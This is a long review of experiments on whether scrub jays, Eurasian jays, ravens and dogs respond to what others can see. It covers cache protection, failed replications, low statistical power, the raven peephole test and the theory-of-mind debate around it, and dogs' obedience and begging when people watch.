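In *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, James Thom and Nicola Clayton tested the last prediction on eight hand-raised scrub jays. They first checked that these birds re-cached after being watched.

In the first experiment, each jay had two 15-minute sessions, five minutes apart, to hide peanut halves in the same tray. Its cage partner could watch only one of the sessions. To tell the peanuts apart later, Thom and Clayton had used a cocktail stick to prick an X into those for the watched session and a line of dots into those for the private one. When the jays got the tray back in private, they took out a larger share of the watched peanuts than of the private ones for re-caching (p = 0.031). They also re-hid more of the watched ones (p = 0.010).

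Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the expected direction, which is defensible when repeating an earlier finding. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for the first result and 0.02 for the second, so the evidence is respectable but not overwhelming.

Because the jays hid both worms in the same tray, this experiment also tests the simulation. In the virtual bird, failed searches raise the risk for a whole tray, so it should be as likely to move a worm hidden in private as a watched one nearby. The real jays treated the two differently, so they must have remembered something about individual hiding places, perhaps what the partner saw or just a feeling of unease while hiding food there. The result counts against the program as written, but a version that attached stress to individual holes might fit it.

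The second experiment tested whether theft makes jays hide more food. Each jay first had a session with a tray but no food, then another in which it could hide up to 20 peanuts in a different tray. The experimenters took the second tray away and emptied it. When the jay returned 35 minutes later, it found either the emptied tray or the tray from the first session, along with a new tray and 40 fresh peanuts.

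The experimenters had taken an average of about 14 peanuts from each jay, and never fewer than six. This should have been far more stressful than a few failed searches caused by memory errors. But the jays hid about as many of the fresh peanuts as they did after getting the unused tray back (p = 0.73), and the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlapped almost completely. The jays had noticed the theft, since they put a smaller share of their peanuts in the robbed tray than in the unused one (p = 0.007).

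A test with only eight birds can't rule out a small effect, and nobody measured whether the theft stressed them. Thom and Clayton also measured how much new food the jays hid, not how much old food they moved, since the robbed tray had no old food left. Measuring new caching is a fair test of the published model because the model treats caching and re-caching as the same urge. A defender could separate the two urges and say that stress increases only re-caching, but the model would then lose much of the simplicity that made it appealing, as well as its support from studies of how much birds store.

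Thom and Clayton didn't test the other three predictions. They found no difference between watched and private sessions in how many peanuts the jays left unhidden, but they didn't record how often a jay moved each peanut during a session, which is the subject of the first prediction and essential to the whole explanation. They also didn't check whether re-caching began only after failed searches, or vary how full the trays were. Video of jays hiding and recovering food would be enough to test the predictions about when jays move food.

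The stress model is therefore weak as a general explanation of re-caching, and some researchers think data from ravens also contradict it. The model still shows that a jay can appear to protect the right food without remembering a threat to it.

### A barrier that a jay can see over

One objection to the scrub-jay experiments was that a barrier blocks the view both ways, so a jay behind it may simply like hiding food where it can't see its rival. To avoid this problem, Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, put a T-shaped plastic barrier in front of a window into the next compartment. One arm of the T was transparent and the other opaque, with a tray of sand behind each. The barrier was only 25 cm high, so the jay could see the onlooker from either tray, but the onlooker couldn't see food going into the tray behind the opaque arm.

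The jays put a larger share of their peanuts in the hidden tray when another jay was in the next compartment than when they were alone. They could see the rival from both trays, so a preference for hiding food where no rival is visible can't explain this. The result was therefore stronger evidence that jays respond to what a rival can see than the results with full-height barriers.

The data were limited, though. Two of the eight jays never got used to the barrier, even after three months, so the analysis covered six birds. The one-tailed p-value was 0.03, and the smallest possible with six birds is 1/64, or about 0.016. The jays also hid a median of only 2.5 peanut halves, so putting one half in the other tray changes the share by about 40 percentage points. Too few birds re-cached anything for Legg and Clayton to analyse re-caching.

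Other experiments in the same laboratory suggested that Eurasian jays took further precautions. In *Caching at a distance* (2016), they preferred to hide food far from an onlooker. They had no such preference when eating powdered food, which can't be hidden, so they weren't just keeping their distance from the other bird.

A jay can also protect its stores by choosing what to hide. An animal that has just eaten its fill of one food temporarily loses interest in that food but not in others, an effect called specific satiety. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays* (Ostojić, Legg and colleagues, 2017) first showed that this changes what jays steal. Jays that had eaten their fill of one food took less of it from a tray they had watched a person stock.

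They then let 16 jays, nine California scrub-jays and seven Eurasian jays, hide two foods in front of an onlooker that had eaten its fill of one of them. The jays shifted towards hiding the food the onlooker had already eaten. This makes sense as a defence against theft, since an onlooker that is tired of peanuts has less reason to steal them.

The jays did the same when they had not seen what the onlooker ate. They must have been responding to something the onlooker did while they were hiding food, perhaps how closely it watched each kind of food. Ostojić and colleagues concluded that a flexible way of protecting food need not depend on attributing mental states. In a later analysis of the Eurasian jays alone, the effect remained significant only for the jays that had seen the onlooker eat.

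### Five experiments that found no preference

By 2017, experiments suggested that Eurasian jays responded both to what an onlooker could see and to what it wanted. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (2021) began as an attempt to find out whether the jays could combine the two. Piero Amodio and Benjamin Farrar did the work in Clayton's laboratory with three colleagues, including Clayton herself and Ljerka Ostojić, who had led the study of satiety.

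In the first experiment, a jay watched its neighbour eat either peanuts or macadamia nuts for 15 minutes. It then had one kind of nut to hide in the two trays behind Legg and Clayton's T-shaped barrier. Hiding nuts out of view should matter most when the neighbour still wants that kind. In the second experiment, the jay had both kinds of nut but only one tray, behind either a transparent or an opaque barrier. If the neighbour could see the tray, the jay should have preferred to hide the kind the neighbour had just eaten.

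The jays did neither. Amodio and colleagues then doubted the findings they had built on, so they retested each one separately. Their third experiment was a short version of Legg and Clayton's, with one trial in each condition. The fourth was a direct repeat, with the same barrier, the same food and up to six trials for each bird, and they publicly registered the plan before testing. The fifth returned to satiety and checked whether the transparent barrier in the second experiment had somehow put the jays off.

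Seven jays contributed to the main comparison in each experiment. The medians for the seven tests in which the researchers expected a particular direction were as follows:

| Experiment | Expected behaviour | Median result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hide a larger share out of view when the onlooker still wants that nut | 0.17 when it wanted the nut, 0.50 when it was sated | Wrong |
| 2 | Respond more to the onlooker's satiety when it can see the tray | Shift towards the sated food: −1 nut in view, 0 out of view | Wrong |
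| 2 | In view, hide a larger share of peanuts when the onlooker is sated on peanuts | 0.33 when sated on peanuts, 0.50 when sated on macadamias | Wrong |
| 3 | Hide a larger share out of view when watched | 0.71 watched, 0.54 in private | Right |
| 4 | Hide a larger share out of view when watched | 0.50 watched, 0.44 in private | Right |
| 5, barrier | Hide a larger share of peanuts when the onlooker is sated on peanuts | 0.17 when sated on peanuts, 0.10 when sated on macadamias | Right |
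| 5, no barrier | Hide a larger share of peanuts when the onlooker is sated on peanuts | 0.12 when sated on peanuts, 0.25 when sated on macadamias | Wrong |

None of the seven differences was significant. Four were in the opposite direction to the original effects, about as many as chance would produce, and the other three were much smaller than the original effects.

Even that count may overstate the support for the original findings. For the shares in the third and fourth experiments, the one-tailed p-values were 0.59 and 0.56. A one-tailed value above 0.5 normally means that the data go in the opposite direction to the prediction, but the medians here are in the predicted direction. This isn't necessarily an error, because a median can disagree with a test that uses every bird's result. Either way, the direct repeat gives no evidence that jays preferred the hidden tray when watched.

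It doesn't give much evidence against such a preference either. In the fourth experiment the jays hid a median of 1.83 items per trial, even fewer than in the original. Nine birds took part, but two hid too little for the researchers to compare their shares between conditions.

### Too few birds, or the wrong birds

Amodio and colleagues give low statistical power as one likely reason for the failures. If four in five jays shared a tendency, a simple count of seven birds would detect it only about one time in five. Five independent experiments of that size would all miss it about 31% of the time. The five actual experiments mostly used the same birds, so they were not independent, which makes a run of failures even less surprising.

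Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so Amodio and colleagues also think the original effects were probably overestimated, especially if similar experiments with negative results went unpublished. At least one such experiment wasn't published in a journal. Crosby's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *A comparative investigation of the attribution of desires and preferences* (2019), includes a repeat of the satiety experiment, and Amodio and colleagues report that the repeat didn't find the effect.

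Their other explanation is that the jays had changed. The colonies were about five years older than in the earlier work, and old rhesus monkeys follow others' gaze less than young ones do. The jays had also spent years hiding food in laboratory trays and finding it untouched a few hours later, so they may have learned that an onlooker in the next compartment never gets to steal.

In a reply published with Weigel's *Decision letter*, the journal editor's request for revisions, the researchers say that jays may quickly learn this about one particular arrangement of barriers and trays. In one of the experiments that the earlier virtual bird copied, people emptied one tray and left the other fully stocked, and over four trials scrub jays hid a growing share of their food in the stocked tray.

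A public review on Sciety, which collects reviews of preprints, calls the explanation based on age or experience "compelling". *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021) adds that some jays kept their nuts and hid them later in the home aviary. A jay that expects to be somewhere safe soon has less reason to take precautions in a test compartment.

But the list of birds weakens part of this explanation. Zeiträg and Jacobs write that the experiments used the same individuals as the earlier studies. In the direct repeat of Legg and Clayton, only one of the nine birds, a female called Hunter, had been a subject in the original. The other eight came from a different colony. Nobody had shown that these eight ever had a habit of hiding food behind the barrier, so the repeat can't show that they lost one. Reusing birds is a better explanation for the fifth experiment, where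 four of the seven had taken part in the original study of satiety.

The eight birds could have learned during the new experiments that the barrier was unnecessary. They had encountered it in the first and third experiments in 2017, a year before the direct repeat. But nothing in the published list suggests that they had used it before the first experiment, and each bird had only two practice trials with it beforehand, both in private. Even so, in that first experiment they put a median of only 17% of their nuts out of view when the onlooker wanted them.

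Jays without this history would provide a clearer test. If experience of safe recoveries is the problem, new birds should protect their food on their first trials and gradually stop, while another group should keep protecting it if the experimenters sometimes let the onlooker steal. But when Amodio and colleagues published, no other laboratory kept Eurasian jays, and the team didn't expect to get a new colony.

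### How far the failures reach

After these failures, we can no longer be confident that Eurasian jays hide food where an onlooker can't see it, or that they prefer to hide food the onlooker is tired of. The doubt about the first claim matters more for what jays understand about seeing, because Legg and Clayton had used a barrier to answer a good objection to the scrub-jay work. The second claim was never strong evidence of mindreading, since the jays seemed to show this preference without knowing what the onlooker had eaten.

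Amodio and colleagues did not test whether Eurasian jays keep their distance from onlookers or choose quieter places to hide food. They also point out that male Eurasian jays change what they feed their partners based on what the partners have just eaten, and that the same males did so again in later studies. Males may have a more lasting reason to attend to other birds during courtship than when guarding food that is never stolen.

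They also did not test scrub jays. The basic finding that scrub jays re-cache after being watched is better supported, because it has held up in several experiments, including Thom and Clayton's with the shared tray. However, all of these experiments came from Clayton's group, and most used fewer than ten birds. The failures with Eurasian jays don't contradict the scrub-jay results, but they are a reason to be more cautious about those that rest on a single small experiment.

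No repeat or meta-analysis of these cache-protection experiments seems to have appeared between 2022 and late 2026. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. The closest work is a preprint by Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, which re-examines 28 published meta-analyses of learning, memory and decision-making in animals. It estimates that the average study had a 17% chance of detecting the effect it tested for, or 9% after a correction for unpublished negative results.

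Mizuno and colleagues also estimate how much a study exaggerates an effect when it reaches significance. The average exaggeration was nearly threefold before the correction and nearly eightfold after it. Of 31 pooled effects that were originally significant, 18 were no longer significant after the correction.

These figures don't transfer directly to jays. The method takes the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true effect for every study in it, so the figures are too pessimistic for a study of a species or task where the effect really is large. The method also provides little evidence about whether a given finding is false. Even after the correction, the estimated chance that a significant result pointed in the wrong direction was about 10%. Exaggerated effects are the more likely problem for the jay experiments.

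Reviews have been slow to take this into account. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 systematic review, still states as fact that corvids can keep track of who was watching and when, and cites the 2006 scrub-jay experiment as evidence.

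## Ravens that follow gaze and guard food from rivals they only hear

Ravens, like jays, hide food and steal it from one another. Thomas Bugnyar, a biologist at the University of Vienna, has run many of the experiments on how ravens respond to what others see. In *Ravens, Corvus corax, follow gaze direction of humans around obstacles* (2004), Bugnyar, Stöwe and Heinrich tested whether hand-raised ravens look where a person is looking. The ravens looked up when the person looked up. When the person looked at something behind a barrier, the ravens moved to where they could see behind it.

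The second response is harder to explain as a reflex, because a bird that only turned its head the same way as the person would look at the barrier. According to Zeiträg, Jensen and Osvath (2022), in *Gaze following*, researchers often take this response as a sign that the follower understands something about the other's point of view. But a raven could instead have learned that when somebody stares towards a barrier, there is often something worth seeing behind it.

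The two responses also develop at different ages. The ravens looked up with the person as fledglings, but did not consistently look behind barriers before they were six months old. This fits the idea that the two responses depend on different brain processes. In mammals, a fast route through the midbrain can turn an animal towards whatever another is facing, and birds have an equivalent. Zeiträg and colleagues think this route is too crude for working out what is behind a barrier, and nobody knows which parts of a bird's brain do that. The simpler response is widespread. Tortoises, lizards and archerfish follow a gaze into the distance, as do northern bald ibises, which failed the barrier test.

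Young ravens may pay more attention to other ravens than to people. Zeiträg and Osvath (2023), in *Differential responses to con- and allospecific visual cues in juvenile ravens*, tested four hand-raised birds from 30 to 95 days of age. In some trials, two young ravens sat facing each other while an experimenter used a laser pointer to draw one bird's gaze to a board above their heads. The other bird looked up in 24 of 41 trials, compared with 9 of 42 without the laser. To check whether the bird was reacting to the laser spot itself, the experimenters also shone the laser with no other raven there, and the bird looked up in 10 of 30 trials. When a familiar person looked up for five seconds, the ravens looked up in 27 of 64 trials, compared with 15 of 61 control trials.

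The birds first followed gaze reliably at 51 to 60 days old. They took about two seconds to respond to another raven, but nearly five to respond to a person. When Zeiträg and Osvath counted only looks within five seconds, the ravens no longer looked up significantly more in test trials with people than in control trials.

After looking up, the ravens often looked back at the demonstrator. Developmental psychologists call this "checking back" and think it shows that the follower expected to find something and didn't. Human infants start to do it at about eight months, while the ravens did it at 30 days, before they had left the nest. But a chick has good reasons to look back at a sibling or at someone who feeds it, even if it didn't expect to see anything above.

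### Ravens rarely use gaze to find food

Ravens follow gaze well, but they hardly use it to find hidden food. Schloegl, Kotrschal and Bugnyar (2008), in *Do common ravens (Corvus corax) rely on human or conspecific gaze cues*, had a person indicate which of several objects contained hidden food. The ravens reliably chose an object that the person had touched, but made little use of the person's pointing or looking. They also did no better than chance when they could see the gaze of another raven that knew where the food was.

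In *Modifying the object-choice task* (2008), the same three researchers then tried changes that had helped chimpanzees. The person walked up to the cup while looking at it, made a sound while looking, or could see the food inside. Two of seven ravens did better than chance in some of these conditions, but the researchers thought those two had simply learned the task. In *Social Cognition in Ravens* (2013), Bugnyar reports that ravens failed to learn to use gaze from either people or other ravens in more than 100 trials.

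If ravens understood that another raven looks at food it knows about, they should have searched where the informed raven was looking, but they didn't. However, chimpanzees also do badly in cooperative tasks like these.

Bugnyar argues that these failures also count against the sceptical view that ravens guard their food by reading a rival's head and eyes, because ravens from the same group ignored those cues when they could have led to food. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a raven could treat a staring rival as a threat without treating its stare as a clue to where food is.

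### Rivals that saw one cache and not the other

At a large carcass, ravens carry off load after load of meat and hide each some distance away, while other ravens follow and watch. *Observational learning and the raiding of food caches in ravens* (2002) found that captive ravens needed to see food being hidden to find and steal it. The thieves watched inconspicuously from a distance, while the owners usually hid their food behind obstacles. *Social attention across development in common ravens and carrion/hooded crows* (2025) reports that young ravens and crows also used barriers, and used them more when handling food than when handling objects.

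Ravens can remember where others hid food for at least a day, so a raven that saw the hiding is a greater threat to the food than one that didn't. Bugnyar and Heinrich (2005), in *Ravens, Corvus corax, differentiate between knowledgeable and ignorant competitors*, tested whether ravens treat these two kinds of rival differently. They varied which birds could see food being hidden, then watched how the food's owner and a possible thief each behaved when one of those birds was around. Owners went back to retrieve or defend their food when a raven that had been there during the hiding came near, but stayed away from the food when the other raven had arrived later.

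The thieves distinguished between the two kinds of rival as well. They approached the food quickly when the rival had also seen it being hidden, and held back when the rival had not. An informed rival may get to the food first, while digging straight away in front of an uninformed one might show it where the food is. In this test, the uninformed rival had been behind an opaque curtain during the hiding, where the thief could hear it but not see it. The thieves may therefore have remembered only which birds they had seen during the hiding, like the scrub jays in the towel experiments.

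Thieves also take account of the owner and usually wait until it has gone. If an experimenter keeps it from leaving, they first search places where there is no food. In *Pilfering ravens (Corvus corax) adjust their behaviour to social context and identity of competitors*, Bugnyar and Heinrich (2006) consider whether the thieves are hiding their intentions from the owner or simply avoiding a dangerous bird.

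In *Knower–guesser differentiation in ravens*, Bugnyar (2011) tested whether ravens stealing food take account of what a rival has seen. A person hid food in two places while the subject watched. One rival saw only the first hiding and another saw only the second. Later, the subject got a head start to steal the food with one of these rivals present. The ravens first took the food that this rival had seen being hidden, which was sensible because the other piece was safer for the moment. They did this from their first trial, so they can't have learned it during the experiment. When a rival had seen both hidings, they went quickly to either place.

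The head start kept the subject from just following the rival's first move. The person had also placed the covers so that the rival, but not the subject, could see both pieces of food during the test. The rival therefore had no reason to stare at one place more than the other, whatever it had seen earlier.

It also means both pieces of food were equally at risk by then, so a raven that had worked out what its rival could see at that moment would have had no reason to prefer one. The ravens instead chose based on what the rival had been able to see earlier, perhaps because they couldn't tell from their side that the food was exposed.

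In another experiment, the rival sat on a perch behind a curtain with a window at perch height. The subject could see the rival through the window, but the curtain blocked the rival's view of the food being hidden. The ravens had no preference between the two places, just as when an uncut curtain had hidden the rival completely. If they had remembered only which bird was in sight during each hiding, they should have chosen as before.

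This is better evidence than the scrub-jay experiments with a towel, because the subject could see the rival even when the rival couldn't see the food, but several simpler explanations remain. The subject saw less of the rival through the window than with the curtain up, so it may have remembered that rival less well. A rival that can't see the food may also hold its head or body differently, and Bugnyar accepts that the experiment couldn't fully rule out such cues. He adds that the ravens might have tracked the rival's line of sight, and concludes that neither these experiments nor similar ones with jays and chimpanzees unequivocally show that animals attribute mental states.

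### A recorded raven and an open peephole

In all these tests, the subject saw its rival at some point. In a 2016 experiment, Bugnyar and colleagues tested whether ravens would guard their food from a rival they could only hear, if they had reason to think it could see them. They used a version of Heyes's goggles test, with a peephole in place of the goggles.

The experiment used two adjacent rooms with two windows in the wall between them. Each window had a wooden cover with a peephole two centimetres wide, and both the cover and the peephole could be opened or closed. A raven in one room received four pieces of cheese and dry dog food and had four minutes to hide them. Potential thieves were in the other room.

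In the baseline, the peepholes stayed closed. The ravens in the two rooms could see each other when the windows were open, but only hear each other when the windows were closed. When they were watched, the ravens finished hiding each piece faster and went back less often to improve the hiding place. The main test used those two differences as its measures.

After four minutes, the experimenters always let the other ravens in to look for the food while its owner was still there, whether or not those ravens had been able to watch. The owners therefore had no reason to think that nobody would steal their food, which is what Amodio and colleagues suspected their Eurasian jays had learned.

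The ravens then had to learn to use the peephole. A person in the other room called each bird's name and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. Once the bird looked through, the person hid the cheese in the sand and opened a door so the bird could come and find it. To pass, a raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. Nine of the ten ravens passed in two or three sessions. The tenth, Rufus, seemed afraid of the peepholes and took no further part.

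In the main test, the windows were closed and one peephole was open. The next room had no raven in it, only a hidden loudspeaker that played a call just before the raven being tested received its food, the sound of flapping wings about 30 seconds later, and another call during the second minute. The recordings came from ravens in the baseline trials with the windows closed, so they did not come from a bird that was watching food being hidden. Each raven had two of these trials, mixed in with eight baseline trials.

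The nine ravens finished hiding their food faster with the peephole open than in the baseline trials with the windows closed (p = 0.012). They also returned to improve their hiding places less often (p = 0.024). Judging from the published statistics, eight of the nine made fewer of these visits and the ninth did not change. The birds returned just to look at their food about equally often in all conditions, so they weren't generally afraid to go near it.

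This behaviour makes sense given how ravens find hidden food. They learn little from where another bird is looking but readily notice what it touches. A raven that might be watched therefore gives away less if it hides its food quickly and then leaves the place alone, though it can still look at the food occasionally.

Emery and Clayton object that Bugnyar and colleagues chose these measures after the fact. They argue that neither is a typical way for ravens to protect food, and that the more obvious precautions did not differ between conditions. Bugnyar's team did choose the measures before the peephole tests, but they used the first baseline trials to do so, and those trials made up half of the baseline data in the final comparison. If a measure was chosen partly because the unobserved ravens happened to be slow in those trials, the same trials would have made the ravens at the peephole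 look faster. All nine birds were quicker near the peephole, so this bias probably does not explain the whole result, but it may have exaggerated the difference.

Neither measure differed significantly between the peephole trials and the open-window trials (corrected p = 0.08 for speed and 0.94 for visits to improve the hiding place). With so few birds, this is weak evidence that the ravens treated an open peephole just like an open window.

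The peephole showed only part of the room, so the ravens could have hidden their food out of view. They put an average of 2.78 pieces out of view and 1.78 in view, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.297). The test assumes that chance would divide the food equally between the two areas, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the room the peephole showed. Bugnyar and colleagues suggest that ravens need to see an observer to use barriers well.

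### Combinations the experiment left out

The ravens were supposed to respond to two things together, a sign that another raven was nearby and an opening through which it could see them. The experiment tested only three combinations of openings and sounds:

| Openings between the rooms | Raven in the next room | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows open | Live raven, seen and heard | Yes |
| Everything closed | Live raven, heard only | Yes |
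| One peephole open | Recorded sounds, no raven | Yes |
| One peephole open | Silence, no raven | No |
| Everything closed | Recorded sounds, no raven | No |
| One peephole open | Live raven, heard only | No |

The main comparison was between the second row, with a closed peephole and sounds from a live raven, and the third, with an open peephole and recorded sounds. The result could therefore be due to the open peephole, the recordings or both. The most informative design would have tested all four combinations of recordings or silence with an open or closed peephole, but the experiment included only one of them.

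Trials with an open peephole and no sound would show whether the hole itself made the ravens hurry. Bugnyar and colleagues think the hole is unlikely to have done so, because the birds had never hidden food near an open peephole and so had not learned to hurry near one. They add that the ravens were afraid of the holes at first, but that fear could have made them hurry, even if it had faded enough for them to pass the training.

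Emery and Clayton suggest that the ravens may have been generally cautious in a strange situation. A live raven moves around and calls when it likes, but the loudspeaker stayed in one place and made three sounds at set times. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that cautious birds would have hidden less food or stayed away from it, and these ravens did neither. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on knowing how a mildly nervous raven behaves. Trials with recordings and no peephole would have shown that directly.

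A more natural test would leave the peephole open with a live raven in the next room. The experimenters would have to keep the birds from seeing each other, because a subject that saw an eye at the hole would again have a visible cue.

Emery and Clayton also point out that the peepholes were close to the ground, so a raven might have looked through and seen that nobody was there. They suggest putting the holes higher up and playing sounds either beside the peephole or from the back of the room. Ravens should be able to tell these locations apart, and if they understand what the other bird can see, they should worry more when the sound comes from beside the hole.

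Despite these problems, Emery and Clayton call the experiment a significant step forward. It came closer than earlier raven tests to removing the rival's gaze as a cue, and the ravens did change their behaviour. Without the missing trials, though, we can't be confident that they changed it because they thought a raven they could hear might also see them.

### Seeing, or an unobstructed line

Even if further trials showed that ravens guard their food only when the peephole is open and they hear another raven, researchers would still disagree about what this implies about ravens' minds.

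Bugnyar and colleagues argue that such behaviour meets Whiten's standard for an intervening variable. An open window and the sound of a raven near an open peephole are very different cues, yet both lead a raven to hide its food quickly and to stop improving the hiding place. A single internal state, such as "another raven can see this", would explain this. They argue that simple links between cues and responses can't explain the whole pattern, because the ravens had never met another raven at an open peephole. They also think the results count against the stress model, which predicts more hiding and more visits to the food when a raven is being watched.

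Their earlier conference abstract, *Do ravens transfer their own past visual access to unseen competitors* (2015), described ravens as mentally simulating rivals and the rivals' ability to see. The final article claims more cautiously that ravens generalise from their own experience to the possibility that another bird can see them. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, the University of Vienna's press release about the article, Bugnyar says the birds combine what they hear with their own experience of looking through the hole.

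Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, argue that the ravens needed no idea of seeing. Daniel Povinelli, who helped to formulate the logical problem, is one of the four authors. They describe reasoning that would produce the same behaviour:

1. I can hear a raven in the next room.
2. From some places in that room, there is an unobstructed line to where I am.
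3. The raven could be in one of those places.
4. I should therefore guard my food.

A mindreading raven would add a step before the last one: from there, the other raven might see me, learn where my food is and steal it later. Kuznar and colleagues say that this step is unnecessary, because the first three already lead to the right behaviour. They also reject the idea that sounds and sights are fundamentally different kinds of evidence. A gazelle that hears a tiger in a thicket can run away without seeing it or thinking about its mind.

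Their account does not yet explain how the ravens knew that an open peephole gives a clear line of sight. They might have worked this out from the hole's shape or learned it by looking through. Kuznar and colleagues point out that only ravens that completed the training took the main test, so nobody knows whether the training mattered. Experimenters could find out by giving one group of ravens the usual training and another group equal time near an open peephole that they never look through. The second group would need some other way to get used to the hole.

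If both groups guarded their food equally well, their own experience of looking through the hole would not explain the behaviour, and the experiment would not be a goggles test. If only the trained group guarded its food, those ravens would have applied something they learned from their own point of view to another bird's. A sceptic could still say, as Lurz did about the goggles, that they had learned only a fact about holes.

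The training has another weakness as a goggles test. Bugnyar and colleagues stress that the ravens had never met another raven at an open peephole, and the researchers took care that no bird used the peephole from the rival's side. But during training, a person on that side had called the raven's name and held up cheese for it. The ravens could have learned directly from this that someone beyond an open peephole may take an interest in them, without inferring it from their own ability to see through the hole. Using a machine instead of a person to show and hide the cheese would remove this possibility.

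The ravens showed no clear preference for hiding food out of view of the peephole, which is a problem for both accounts. A raven that thought about what a bird at the peephole could see should have preferred those places, and so should one that tracked unobstructed lines, because no such line ran from the peephole to them. If the lack of a clear preference is real, the ravens may have relied on something simpler than either account suggests, such as a sense that the whole room was exposed whenever another raven was nearby and the hole was open.

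Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, propose a third account that lies between the other two. On this account, an animal could track what others perceive, know and even believe, within limits, without representing these states as such. At one stage of their theory, the animal represents "encounterings", which are relations between an individual and the objects in its visual field. The animal also assumes that others can't set out to get a particular piece of food unless they have encountered it. A raven that wants to keep its cheese would therefore try to prevent others from encountering it.

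Bugnyar and colleagues think their ravens may fit this description if the theory is extended. The ravens would have to represent what a bird they can't see might encounter, and work this out from their own experience. This begins to look like experience projection, though the ravens' choice of hiding places suggests that it is still less than human theory of mind.

Some philosophers doubt that this account really differs from behaviour reading, since an encountering consists of relations that an animal can observe or work out. One contributor to the online *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* shares that doubt but is even more critical of behaviour reading, arguing that it is so loosely defined that its defenders can invent a rule to fit almost any result.

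That complaint about Kuznar and colleagues is partly fair. They doubt that any experiment could show that ravens represent seeing unless researchers fundamentally change their methods. But they accept that animals can remember others, infer their presence from sounds, work out where they might be and act on possible lines of sight. This leaves little practical disagreement about what ravens can do. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these abilities amount to a concept of seeing or whether that concept requires something more, such as an idea of what seeing is like for the other bird.

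Hand-rearing may have taught these ravens skills that wild ravens lack, since they had lived with people from about four weeks old. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that human children also grow up depending on others for food and learning from them, and nobody thinks this makes children's theory of mind less real. They accept, though, that parent-raised ravens would be worth testing.

### Later tests

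No one seems to have published a repeat of the peephole experiment with ravens as of late 2026, so the finding still rests on nine birds from one research station, each with two peephole trials.

In *Are ravens mislead by human cues in a change of location false belief task?*, written for a master's degree, Bugnyar's student Hiß (2022) looked for signs of a more demanding ability, understanding false beliefs. Seven ravens watched one person hide food under a cover and then move it under a different cover. A second person either saw the move or was away during it, and afterwards always indicated the first cover. Each raven had 12 trials of each kind, mixed with 36 other trials.

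A raven that understood the second person's beliefs might treat the advice differently depending on whether that person knew about the move. But the ravens usually chose the first cover in both conditions, although they had seen the food leave it. Hiß suggests that they may have been drawn to whichever cover had featured most recently. This is plausible, and it makes the task a poor test of whether ravens understand beliefs. The task also relied on advice from a person, while ravens' best results come from competition with other ravens. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether they understand what a rival can see.

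Researchers have also adapted the idea for dogs, which depend less than ravens on hiding food from thieves. In an experiment by Lonardo and colleagues, dogs did not use their own experience of unfamiliar barriers to infer what a person could see. *Canine perspective taking* (2025) built on the raven experiment to examine whether dogs can anticipate the behaviour of a person they can't see.

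## Dogs that behave differently when a person is watching

Ravens and jays guard food from thieves of their own species. Pet dogs more often come into conflict with people, who tell them to leave food alone. Many tests recreate that conflict: a person forbids a dog to take some food, then either watches the dog or does something else.

In 2003 Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who had worked on the chimpanzee contests, and two colleagues tested this on 12 dogs. *Obey or Not Obey?* (Schwab and Huber, 2006) describes the procedure. The experimenter put a piece of dry dog food on the floor and told the dog not to take it. She then sat and watched the dog, faced it with her eyes closed, faced it while playing a handheld computer game, sat with her back to it or left the room.

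The dogs took less food when the person watched them than in most of the other conditions. They also approached it by a more roundabout route, and spent more of the time sitting and less lying down. When she was not watching, they tended to go to the food more directly or more quickly. They took more food even when her body and head still faced them but her eyes were closed.

A dog could learn to behave differently when watched without any idea of what seeing is. People often stop a dog from stealing when they are facing it with their eyes open, but seldom when they have turned away. The dogs probably learned this before the experiment, because the experimenter didn't react to what they did in the first session and reacted in only one trial in five after that.

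### Owners who read, watch television or leave

Schwab and Huber thought the 2003 experiment might not have shown everything dogs can do. The experimenter was a stranger, so the dogs couldn't know what would happen if they disobeyed her, and the test room was unfamiliar. Schwab and Huber therefore tested 16 dogs in their owners' living rooms in Vienna. The owner told the dog once to lie down, then spent a minute watching it, reading a book, watching television, reading with their back turned, or out of the room. In a third of the trials, the dog's favourite food lay 1.5 metres away.

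These activities remove one cue at a time. An owner who is reading still has their head and body turned towards the dog, while one watching television has only their body turned towards it. If dogs used every cue, they should have become less obedient at each step.

Without food, the share of trials in which the dogs lay still for the whole minute fell at each step, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.135). In these trials, the dogs did get up sooner when the owner had left or turned away than when the owner was watching. With food, they got up more often when the owner had left than when the owner was watching (p = 0.018).

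Schwab and Huber chose dogs that were likely to behave differently when a person watched them than when the person left. They started with 41 dogs and excluded 13 that did not take the food within a minute when left alone. They also excluded dogs that often disobeyed when there was no food. This is a sensible way to study the conditions between watching and leaving, since a dog that never steals can't show when it feels free to. But we can't tell from the experiment how common this behaviour is among dogs.

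### Begging from someone who can see

A Hungarian team tested whether dogs also notice attention when they want help from people. Nineteen dogs could beg from either of two women, each holding a sandwich. In one test, both women faced the dog, but one had a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore hers on her forehead. In another, the women sat at a table, and one turned her head towards the dog while the other turned hers away.

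In both tests, the dogs begged from the attentive woman more often than chance would predict, and they did so more reliably when the women's heads pointed in different directions. Chimpanzees had begged just as readily from a person with a bucket over her head. The dogs couldn't have learned their preference from rewards during the tests, because they got food whichever woman they chose in the blindfold test and none in the table test. But the attentive woman also tried to make eye contact, so the dogs may simply have gone to the person who was looking at them.

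The team also had 17 dogs bring things to their owners. The dogs hesitated more when the owner faced them with a blindfold over the eyes than when the blindfold was on the forehead. The blindfold's position made no difference when the owner's back was turned and an approaching dog couldn't see where it was.

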